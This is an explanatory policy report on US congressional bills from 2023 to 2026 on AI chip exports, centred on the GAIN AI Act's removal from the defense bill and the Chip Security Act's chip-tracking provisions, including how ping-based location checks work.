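# Chip-export bills and frontier AI oversight bills in the US Congress, 2023–2026

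## How Congress makes law on chips and AI

Since 2023, the US Congress has considered two kinds of bills on artificial intelligence. Chip-export bills would limit which AI chips and chipmaking machines can reach China. Oversight bills would place duties on the American companies that build the most capable AI models.

Export bills seem to have done better than oversight bills when measured by votes, but neither of the two votes described here changed the law. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after lobbying by the White House and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to approve the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced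 chips to China.

In this report, a bill has "advanced" when a committee or one chamber has approved it. Congress has "enacted" a bill only when both chambers have passed the same text and that text has become law. The President usually signs the bill into law, but it can also become law without a signature or after Congress overrides a veto.

### From introduction to signature

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, so introduction shows little more than that one lawmaker wanted to propose the idea. Cosponsors, the colleagues who add their names to the bill, are a somewhat better sign of support. The bill then goes to a committee of jurisdiction, the one that handles its subject under the chamber's rules. In the House, several committees may share a bill, while the Senate almost always picks one. Each committee receives far more bills than it can study, and its chair decides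 which ones to take up, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

The chair may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses assess the bill. Hearings attract attention, but a bill can move without one. The more important step is the markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill (recommend it to the full chamber). Committees rarely schedule a markup unless they expect a majority in favor, so approval mostly shows that the chair was willing to advance the bill. The margin is more informative, though a committee of foreign-policy specialists is not representative of the whole House. A reported bill goes on a calendar of measures that the chamber may consider, but many of those never come up before the two-year Congress ends.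 Their sponsors must then reintroduce them and start again. Bills introduced since January 2025 expire in early January 2027.

In the House, leaders of the majority party largely decide which bills get a vote. They bring up most bills under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. They usually send a contested bill to the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of the thirteen seats. The committee sets the terms of debate, and a simple majority can then pass the bill. House passage is therefore good evidence that the leadership was at least willing to let the bill pass.

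Support in the House is weak evidence that a bill will pass the Senate. Unless every senator agrees to proceed, supporters usually need 60 of the 100 votes for cloture, the motion that limits debate, and the process takes days of floor time. One senator's objection can therefore be enough to stop a bill that Senate leaders do not think is worth that time.

Both chambers must pass identical text. Often the second chamber accepts what the first has passed. Otherwise, the two exchange amendments until one accepts the other's version, or they appoint a conference committee to negotiate a compromise, which each chamber must accept or reject without changes. A provision that one chamber approved can be dropped at this stage without any recorded vote against it.

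The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the President does neither, it normally becomes law, except in some cases where Congress has adjourned. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and rarely succeeds, so lawmakers tend to bargain with the White House long before Congress passes a bill. This is awkward for the sponsors of some chip bills, which would limit the administration's own discretion.

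### Riding on the defense bill

A freestanding bill has to get through all of this on its own. Its sponsors can instead try to attach it to a must-pass bill, one whose failure would do so much harm that lawmakers will accept unrelated additions to pass it. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, the annual defense policy bill. Chuzi observed in *Defense Lawmaking* (2020) that legal scholars and most journalists treat it as must-pass. Fiscal 2025 was the 64th consecutive year for which Congress enacted an NDAA, and President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act in December 2025.

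The "must-pass" label is a little odd for the NDAA. The act authorizes defense programs and sets policy, but separate appropriations bills provide the money, so missing a year would not by itself cut off the Pentagon's funding. Many of the act's legal authorities do expire annually, which puts pressure on Congress to pass a new one. The rest of the pressure probably comes from habit and from each Congress's reluctance to be the one that breaks the streak.

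Other committees take advantage of that reliability and often attach their own legislation to the NDAA, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the bill explains. The text for fiscal 2027, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, has nine divisions, including a water resources act and the Fix Our Forests Act.

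A measure can enter the NDAA at several points, starting in committee. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each draft and mark up a version, the Senate committee mostly in closed session. In the House, a committee member whose amendment falls partly under another committee's jurisdiction typically has to bring a letter from that committee's chair, waiving the right to have the bill sent there too. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process presents this requirement as a way to avoid delay. The requirement also gives the other committee's chair something close to a veto at that stage.

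Lawmakers can also add provisions to the NDAA on the floor. In the House, the Rules Committee has sometimes cleared hundreds of amendments to the bill, and members adopt many of them in batches. The lawmakers managing the bill can also offer a manager's amendment, a package of changes they have already agreed on. *Tech* (2026), a July 15 news item posted by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that the Senate package would contain three chip bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips. *Tech* described this as a sign of broad support among senior senators, which seems right, since managers have little reason to include provisions that would lose votes.

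But the same item reported that Senate Democrats had voted the day before against opening debate on the defense bill, because of the war in Iran and the bill's price. A week later the House passed its own version by only 216 to 212, with Democrats overwhelmingly opposed over the same war, as Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). House Republicans had also arranged to attach a disputed voter-identification bill to the defense bill before sending it to the Senate. A must-pass bill can therefore stall for reasons unrelated to chips, and anything attached to it stalls too.

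The last way a provision can enter the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is through negotiation between the chambers. Congress traditionally used a conference committee for the NDAA, but leaders of the two Armed Services Committees may instead agree on a text informally and bring it to each chamber as a new bill or as an amendment to another bill. The fiscal 2025 act was settled informally. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025) lists the final version as a House amendment to a Senate amendment to H.R. 5009, which was neither chamber's own defense bill. Informal talks are hard to follow from outside, and negotiators can drop a provision that one chamber adopted or add one that neither has voted on.

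They usually want the committees of jurisdiction to sign off first. For chip exports, the main ones are House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking chair Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), described the endorsement as significant. A chair's backing can greatly improve a measure's chances. A year earlier, the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025) highlighted three committee priorities that became law through the fiscal 2026 NDAA, including the FIGHT China Act on foreign investment. The GAIN AI Act was dropped from that same bill.

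### The law already behind chip controls

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has long delegated part of that power to the executive branch. The main statute that chip bills build on is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives the President broad authority over dual-use items, meaning those with civilian and military uses. Congress passed ECRA as part of the fiscal 2019 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), as the law firm Wiley noted in *Export Control Reform Act Paves the Way for Tighter Controls* (2018). The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and for the next 17 years presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency. ECRA has no expiration date, as Fergusson, Kerr and Casey point out in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

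An export control is a rule that forbids sending a product abroad or requires a government license to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules and handles the licenses. It keeps a list of controlled items, and whether an exporter needs a license for one depends on why the item is controlled and where it is going. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people subject to extra license requirements.

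The standard for reviewing export license applications matters as much as the requirement to apply. An exporter can expect a refusal under a presumption of denial, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application and may well approve it. Moving a chip from the first standard to the second can therefore open a market even though exporters still need a license.

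The October 2022 chip controls were made under this system. They covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and certain items for making semiconductors. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued them as an interim final rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). An agency can put this type of regulation into force before it has addressed public comments. The rule amended existing regulations, and Congress passed no new statute for it.

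BIS can loosen chip controls by rule as well as tighten them, and it has repeatedly done both since 2022. Nvidia responded to the 2022 controls by cutting the speed of the link between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the modified versions in China. BIS extended the controls to those versions in 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits. In 2025 the second Trump administration first required a license for the H20 and then approved its sale. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes both decisions in detail. On January 15, 2026, BIS loosened the controls further by moving the far more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

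ECRA forbids the government from charging a fee in connection with an export license, but President Trump announced a 25 percent payment on H200 sales to China. The administration collects it as an import tariff under a separate trade law, which it can do because the chips are made in Taiwan and must pass through the United States for testing. Opponents can argue that the tariff is really a license fee. Defenders can reply that it might also apply to some chips for domestic use and would not apply to chips made in America. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the point debatable and finds no court decision that interprets the ban on fees.

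A chip bill often asks Congress to take back or narrow discretion it has already given the executive branch, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can apply the result through its existing license system. If the bill fails, some controls remain at the President's discretion. The executive branch can also impose severe controls without a new bill. Counting statutes therefore misses much of what has happened in export policy, and counting controls credits Congress with work that BIS did.

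### No federal license for frontier models

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to get a license before training or releasing a frontier model. In the oversight debate, "licensing" means this kind of permission, not a license to ship chips abroad.

The executive branch has come closer than Congress to licensing AI models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the government to require reports from developers of the largest models, but it created no license, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule that BIS issued the same month, would have restricted Chinese access to the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed American models. The rule covered transfers of weights abroad, not training or release within the United States. The Trump administration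 rescinded it later in 2025.

Sponsors of oversight bills have to define their terms before they can impose duties. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Because new releases change which models fit that description, bills usually define the term by training compute, the size of the developer, or both.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It measures the amount of work rather than the speed, so a thousand chips running for ten days can perform as many operations as ten thousand of the same chips running for one day. Much of its appeal to lawmakers is that developers can estimate it before training starts.

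A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a bill's duties apply, often 10²⁶ operations. It is only a rough proxy for capability, because as training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it.

A chip bill usually directs the use of an existing power, while an oversight bill has to create a new one. This difference matters when judging whether the chip bills fared better. Committee approval is the easiest stage to reach, passage by a chamber is harder, and only enactment changes the law. A bill may also have an effect without passing if an administration changes its own rules to prevent its passage.

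## The GAIN AI Act and its removal from the 2025 defense bill

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the bill with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. On September 2, 2025, they filed it as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defense bill.

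### What the text required

The amendment would have added a section to the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the existing chip controls. The text printed in the Congressional Record, *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), covered any chip that met one of several technical tests. Some of these tests used "total processing performance", a score that combines how many operations a chip can do per second with the size of the numbers it works on. A chip was covered if it had a score of at least 2,400 and a performance density (roughly, the score divided by the chip's area) of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

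The other tests concerned bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory or with other chips. Memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second was enough on its own for the bill to cover a chip. This probably explains why the bill covered Nvidia's H20, which has modest processing power for an AI chip but fast memory. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objected that the bill would restrict even chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls.

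Exporters would have needed a license to send covered chips anywhere except to listed countries, mostly allies. They would also have had to certify that American customers came first if the chips were going to a country under a comprehensive US arms embargo, such as China, or to one that hosted or planned to host an embargoed country's military or intelligence facilities.

### An order for 10,000 chips

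Suppose a chipmaker had 10,000 covered chips, a Chinese cloud company wanted all of them, and an American startup was waiting for 2,000. Under the September text, the chipmaker would first have had to post a notice of the planned sale, with the price and quantity, and then wait at least 15 business days. The startup could have claimed its 2,000 chips at the posted price, and other American buyers could have claimed the rest. The Commerce Department would have had to let small requests be combined, so a few modest orders could together have claimed all 10,000 chips.

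If only the startup requests chips, the chipmaker sells it 2,000 and can apply to export the other 8,000. The chipmaker must certify that it has no backlog of American requests for this chip or a comparable one, that it does not expect the export to create a backlog or reduce production capacity for American customers, and that it is not giving foreign buyers better terms. BIS has to deny the license without this certification, and could still deny a certified application for other reasons. The amendment also included a nonbinding statement that the government should deny licenses for any chip scoring 4,800 or more.

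The backlog condition is much stricter than the right of first refusal. If another American customer is waiting for 500 comparable chips, the chipmaker may be unable to certify truthfully that it has no backlog, and that one request would block the export of all 8,000. The September text did not define "backlog" or "comparable", so it was unclear whether a customer waiting for a newer and faster model would count.

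The bill would not have forced the chipmaker to sell to the startup, though. The chipmaker could have kept the chips, or sold them in an exempt country such as Japan without certifying anything. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that Senator Banks called the measure "simply an American first amendment", but it would have put American buyers ahead only of those in non-exempt countries such as China.

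### From the Senate bill to the final text

Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, included GAIN in the manager's amendment that would replace the committee's text of the Senate defense bill. Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained to congressional leaders on September 5 that the measure had skipped the usual committee review (Neuffer, 2025). The complaint was fair, though skipping that review was not unusual for a defense bill.

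John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, also submitted a GAIN amendment in the House, but the House passed its defense bill on September 10, by 231 to 196, without GAIN or two other chip-related bills, according to the law firm Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). Later that month, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure from their version too, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

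Sacks did not stop GAIN in the Senate. On October 9, senators agreed to Wicker's amendment by unanimous consent and then passed the defense bill 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). Washington Technology described the package that contained GAIN as noncontroversial, though the chip industry and a White House adviser were both trying to block the provision.

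Banks kept rewriting the bill after the Senate passed it. He told reporters that the new version was "stronger in a lot of ways", according to Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025). That was partly true, because the revised text, introduced on November 6 as the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), covered sales to companies anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country of concern.

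The new version was narrower in other ways. It applied only to chips designed or marketed for data centers, and it dropped the license requirement for most of the world. It also defined a backlog as formally documented requests that the seller could not fill within normal lead times. In the example above, the startup's signed order for delivery in eight months would no longer count as a backlog if eight months was a normal wait. The startup could still use its right of first refusal, but it would have to take material steps to complete the purchase within 15 business days of asking.

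The revision also eased licensing for American cloud companies. A company that BIS designated as "trusted" could ship chips to most countries without some of the usual licenses, provided that it kept ownership and control of the chips and kept at least half of its covered computing power in the United States. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run data centers abroad, responded well to the changes, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The new bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, including Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, had introduced a similar bill in the House a week earlier.

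None of this persuaded the White House. By November 19 its legislative affairs office had joined Sacks's effort, and officials were calling lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, to ask them to oppose GAIN. Axios put the measure's chances at "slim to none". On December 3 Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had kept it out of the defense bill. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump that day, probably too late to have decided the outcome.

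The leaders of the two Armed Services Committees negotiated the final text without a conference committee and released it on December 8. The House approved it 312 to 112 on December 10, and the Senate approved it 77 to 20 on December 17. Trump signed it the next day.

### Were American buyers short of chips?

Supporters based their case on the scarcity of advanced chips. In *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, Warren argued that American companies faced long waits and should not have to stand in line behind Chinese technology giants. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in the group's *Senate NDAA includes US first AI chip sales provision* that while chips are scarce, each advanced chip sold abroad is one that the United States cannot use.

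In the amendment, Banks and Warren wrote that Americans had to wait many months, if not longer, for the latest chips, but gave no figures. Some media reports also described Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips as sold out.

Nvidia called those reports wrong. In a statement carried in TipRanks' *Nvidia says rumors of sold out chips categorically false*, the company said that cloud companies could rent out every H100 and H200 they had online, but that it could fill any new order for those models without delay. Both accounts may be right, since a startup looking to rent computing power could have found little available while a company buying chips directly could get them. Nvidia's assurance of prompt delivery covered only those two older models. The company also said that H20 sales did not reduce the supply of Blackwell, its newest line, but this does not show that there was enough.

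The supporters' claim that Chinese buyers were causing the wait was the weaker part of their case. In August 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it had not yet shipped any H20 chips under the China licenses it had just received, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall*. Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) reported that several Chinese companies stopped testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, in September. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* noted that Chinese customers could buy only cut-down chips, while Americans could get the full versions. It seems unlikely that many American buyers were waiting behind Chinese ones that fall.

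The argument was more convincing as a warning about possible future sales. According to MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, Nvidia was asking the government to approve Blackwell sales to China and was developing a Blackwell-based chip, the B30A, for that market. Huang had told investors that China could be a $50 billion market for Nvidia in 2025 if it could offer competitive products there. Orders on that scale could well have lengthened waits for American customers if they drew on the same production capacity.

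Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones and called the bill an attempt to solve "a problem that does not exist", according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Hates the GAIN AI Act*. The company had an interest in saying so, but others gave similar accounts. CSIS quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying in July that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) cited two earnings calls from late October. Microsoft's finance chief said the company had been short of space or power rather than chips, and Amazon's chief executive said power might be the bottleneck, though chips could become the bottleneck later.

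But Amazon and Microsoft are among the largest buyers of AI chips, so their experience is a poor guide to how startups and universities, which the amendment was supposed to help, have fared. Nvidia's claim seems sound for the biggest customers but unproven for small ones. Settling the question would require order records showing how long each kind of buyer waited.

Opponents also had to explain why the bill would do so much damage if there was no shortage, since a chipmaker that could fill every American order promptly should have been able to sign the certification and keep exporting. Neuffer argued that the wording made certification practically impossible, because manufacturers make many chips to order, so ordinary production time might count as a backlog, and because any American could hold up an export indefinitely just by expressing interest.

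Those were reasonable objections to the September text, and the November version addressed much of both. Brookings still found it too vague, because regulators and companies could disagree about what lead time was standard, and a company that had honestly predicted no backlog over the next 12 months might look dishonest if one later developed. Brookings also argued that foreign buyers would offer less if an American buyer could take the chips at the last minute. Sellers would face these lower offers even if every American order arrived on time.

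The White House objected to GAIN's effect on markets abroad. Sacks wanted American chips to dominate worldwide and warned that extra paperwork would send customers to Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker. Huang later called GAIN "even more detrimental" than the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. Both measures aimed to reserve chips for American users, but the diffusion rule would have severely limited exports to most of the world, while GAIN's certification requirement applied to a much smaller group of countries.

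The September version gave Sacks some grounds for concern. Neuffer counted more than 140 additional countries that it would have restricted, although for most of them the filed text required only a license and no certification. The November version removed that license requirement and made it easier for trusted American companies to send chips to their own data centers abroad. The White House still opposed the bill, so by then its objection was probably mostly about sales to China. It is hard to say how much GAIN would have cost Nvidia there. If Chinese companies were already turning away from Nvidia's chips, the bill would have blocked few sales and therefore freed few chips for Americans.

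### What Senate passage was worth

The Senate passed the defense bill 77 to 20 in October, when it included the GAIN AI Act, and by the same margin in December, after the provision had been removed. Neither vote measures support for the provision, because senators had accepted Wicker's package without a roll call and in December could only approve or reject the negotiated text. The provision was easy to remove because no member of either chamber had to vote against putting American customers first.

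Passage gave Banks and Warren a place in the negotiations, and opponents could no longer ignore the bill and had to work to get it taken out. But this gave the bill little protection once the White House objected. GAIN's absence from the House version does not by itself explain its removal. Limits on American investment in Chinese technology were also missing from that version, as Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* reported, and those limits survived.

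*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a July statement from Senator Jim Banks' office, said that the administration had built GAIN's core principles into its January rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip. As the bill's sponsor, Banks has an incentive to present its defeat as a partial victory. But the same rule made it easier to sell the H200 to China, and the chip scores far above 4,800, the level at which the September text had called for denying licenses.

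## The Chip Security Act and the tracking of exported chips

The Chip Security Act deals with chips that reach China illegally, usually through a buyer in a third country. It would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of checking that advanced AI chips have not ended up somewhere forbidden. The GAIN AI Act, by contrast, dealt with chips that companies sell openly to China.

Nvidia has changed its account of whether AI chips are being diverted. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and noted that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two metric tons. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) compares the two statements. Nvidia still regards the quantity as small. *Rep.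 Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in October the company called diversion "a drop in the bucket" next to the computing power China already has.

### The Super Micro indictment

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. They are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

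Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro shipped many of them through Taiwan to the company, which then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors did not say how much of that total reached China, but they allege that at least $510 million worth did between late April and mid-May 2025, around the time Huang was denying that there was any evidence of diversion.

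The alleged cover-up is the part of the case most relevant to the bill. Prosecutors say the defendants filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers to pass an audit by Super Micro's compliance staff in August 2025. Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again for a Commerce Department inspection. According to the indictment, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

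The defendants are presumed innocent. Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which stressed this in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

A week after the unsealing, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described the indictment as giving the effort new urgency. Unlike GAIN's sponsors, the bill's sponsors could also plausibly claim to be helping the White House. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who introduced the bill, said it supported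 President Trump's AI Action Plan and drew on technical help from the administration.

### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version, S. 1705, in May 2025. Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties followed with the House version, H.R. 3447, on May 15. It would have required chipmakers to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

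The text that the committee approved ten months later was slower and more flexible. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critical reading by a blogger with no legal background, compared the deadlines:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
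| Rules on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the study supports them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

Rehman assumes that the chip industry got the deadlines extended. The timing fits, since trade groups wrote to the committee in July 2025 to complain about the tracking requirements, and by August 29 Huizenga had a draft with a one-year deadline. He was trying to attach the bill to the fiscal 2026 defense bill (Huizenga 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*). Huizenga has also credited "industry feedback" with improving the bill, though without tying it to the deadlines.

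The committee text also changed what a mechanism has to prove. The August draft required one that "permits location verification", while the committee's version required reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". Huizenga redrafted the bill again in June 2026 for the fiscal 2027 defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) defines destinations of concern as countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, plus any others the Commerce Secretary adds. Under this wording, an exporter might not need to know which city a chip is in, as long as it can show that the chip is not in China.

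The June text allows four kinds of mechanism:

- regular on-site audits or inventories
- regular statements from a US-based company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- "ping-based" checks, in which a server sends the chip a message and times the reply
- anything else that Commerce decides can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip

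Under the second option, the company making the statements would have to show that it keeps continuous control of the chips. This option would suit a large American cloud company with data centers abroad. Commerce could also vary the requirements by region and company, for example by demanding pings in Malaysia while accepting statements in Ireland.

The two drafts cover mostly the same chips. Both use existing export-control categories for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, and both exclude chips not marketed for data centers. The June text also excludes ordinary central processors and network-switch chips. Its requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States or to manufacturers, such as Taiwan's TSMC, that make chips but do not design them.

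The duty to report diversion changed twice. The August 2025 text would have required license holders to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or the wrong hands, or had been tampered with. An exporter that did not look for such information would have had little to report. The March 2026 text was stronger because it required Commerce to write a rule under which companies would report every case where a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. In June the words "includes a reporting requirement" became "may include a reporting requirement", so Commerce could leave the duty out.

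Commerce would also decide what is feasible, because the June text ties the verification requirement to the department's own recommendations. The committee text would have made Commerce require verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that were feasible on the day of enactment. Under the June text, the department would study the possible mechanisms and their costs, consult chip companies and outside experts, and report to Congress within 210 days. It would propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year. From the second year, it would study possible improvements annually.

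The June text also includes a waiver that would let Commerce suspend the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed figures. That is a demanding test, but a Commerce Secretary who disliked location tracking would probably not need a waiver, because the department could recommend audits and company statements without ever requiring location pings.

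### Finding a chip by signal delay

A ping-based check relies on the fact that signals take time to travel. In a talk in May 2025, Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, described a version that uses cryptographic challenges. Bill Foster is an Illinois Democrat, a physicist by training and a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act. A basic check would work like this:

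1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from a device holding that chip's key.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

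Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second. Suppose the reply arrives after 20 milliseconds, or 0.02 seconds. A signal can cover 4,000 kilometers in that time, but it had to go out and come back, so the chip is at most 2,000 kilometers away:

200,000 km/s × 0.02 s ÷ 2 = 2,000 km

The chip may be much closer than that. Cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs time to sign the number. These delays make the circle around the server larger than necessary, but the chip is still inside it. If signing always took at least 6 milliseconds, the server could subtract that time and shrink the circle to 1,400 kilometers. But if a smuggler found a way to sign faster, the chip could be outside the smaller circle.

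A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot eliminate the signal's travel time, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot reply to a server in Singapore as quickly as a chip in Singapore can. A fast enough reply can therefore rule out Shenzhen, but a slow one is only a reason to look further, because a bad connection can also slow the reply of a chip in Singapore.

Server placement is therefore very important. A 20-millisecond reply to a server in Bangkok would be nearly useless for ruling out China, because Guangzhou and Kunming are both within 2,000 kilometers. A 5-millisecond reply would put the chip within 500 kilometers of Bangkok, and therefore outside China, whose border is roughly 800 kilometers away. Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip has to be within the calculated distance of each one.

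Signals travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second in ordinary fiber, but a smuggler could use microwave links, which carry them at close to 300,000. At that speed, a 20-millisecond reply could come from a chip up to 3,000 kilometers away, rather than 2,000. A cautious operator would always use the higher speed. The 5-millisecond reply in Bangkok would still pass, because it would put the chip within 750 kilometers.

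Stealing a chip's key would work better for a smuggler than speeding up the signal, because a computer in Bangkok could then use the key to answer for a chip in China. Forwarding the messages from Bangkok to China would not work, because forwarding takes time. The smuggler could also block the messages. The server would then get no answer, and someone would have to notice and act on it, so the change from "includes" to "may include" substantially weakens the reporting rule.

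Audits and inventories do not rely on pings. An inspector visits the site, counts the servers and compares serial numbers with the sales records, and may also notice things a ping would miss, such as who is running the machines. But an audit covers only one day, and the Super Micro allegations suggest how people might fake one. An inventory kept by the buyer is even weaker if the buyer is part of the scheme. Audits and pings would probably work best together, since a replica server with a real server's serial-number sticker might fool an inspector but could not sign the random number a ping requires.

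Neither method would necessarily stop a Chinese company from renting chips over the internet, because a chip in a Malaysian data center passes a location check no matter who is using it.

### The case against tracking

The chip industry mainly objects that the technology is unproven and could be expensive. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Bot Mutiny. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that the trade groups' letter of July 2025 had asked for a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that the groups were setting up a catch-22 by wanting companies to validate the technology at global scale before Congress required it, while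 opposing the requirement that would lead companies to deploy it.

The group also pointed to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. Google already tracks its own AI chips in its data centers, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill*. These examples are good evidence that location checks can work when the owner cooperates, but much weaker evidence that they would work against smugglers trying to defeat them.

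Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September that pings would be the most cost-effective of the bill's options, as Bot Mutiny noted. Pings could still be expensive, so the cost study in the June text seems worthwhile.

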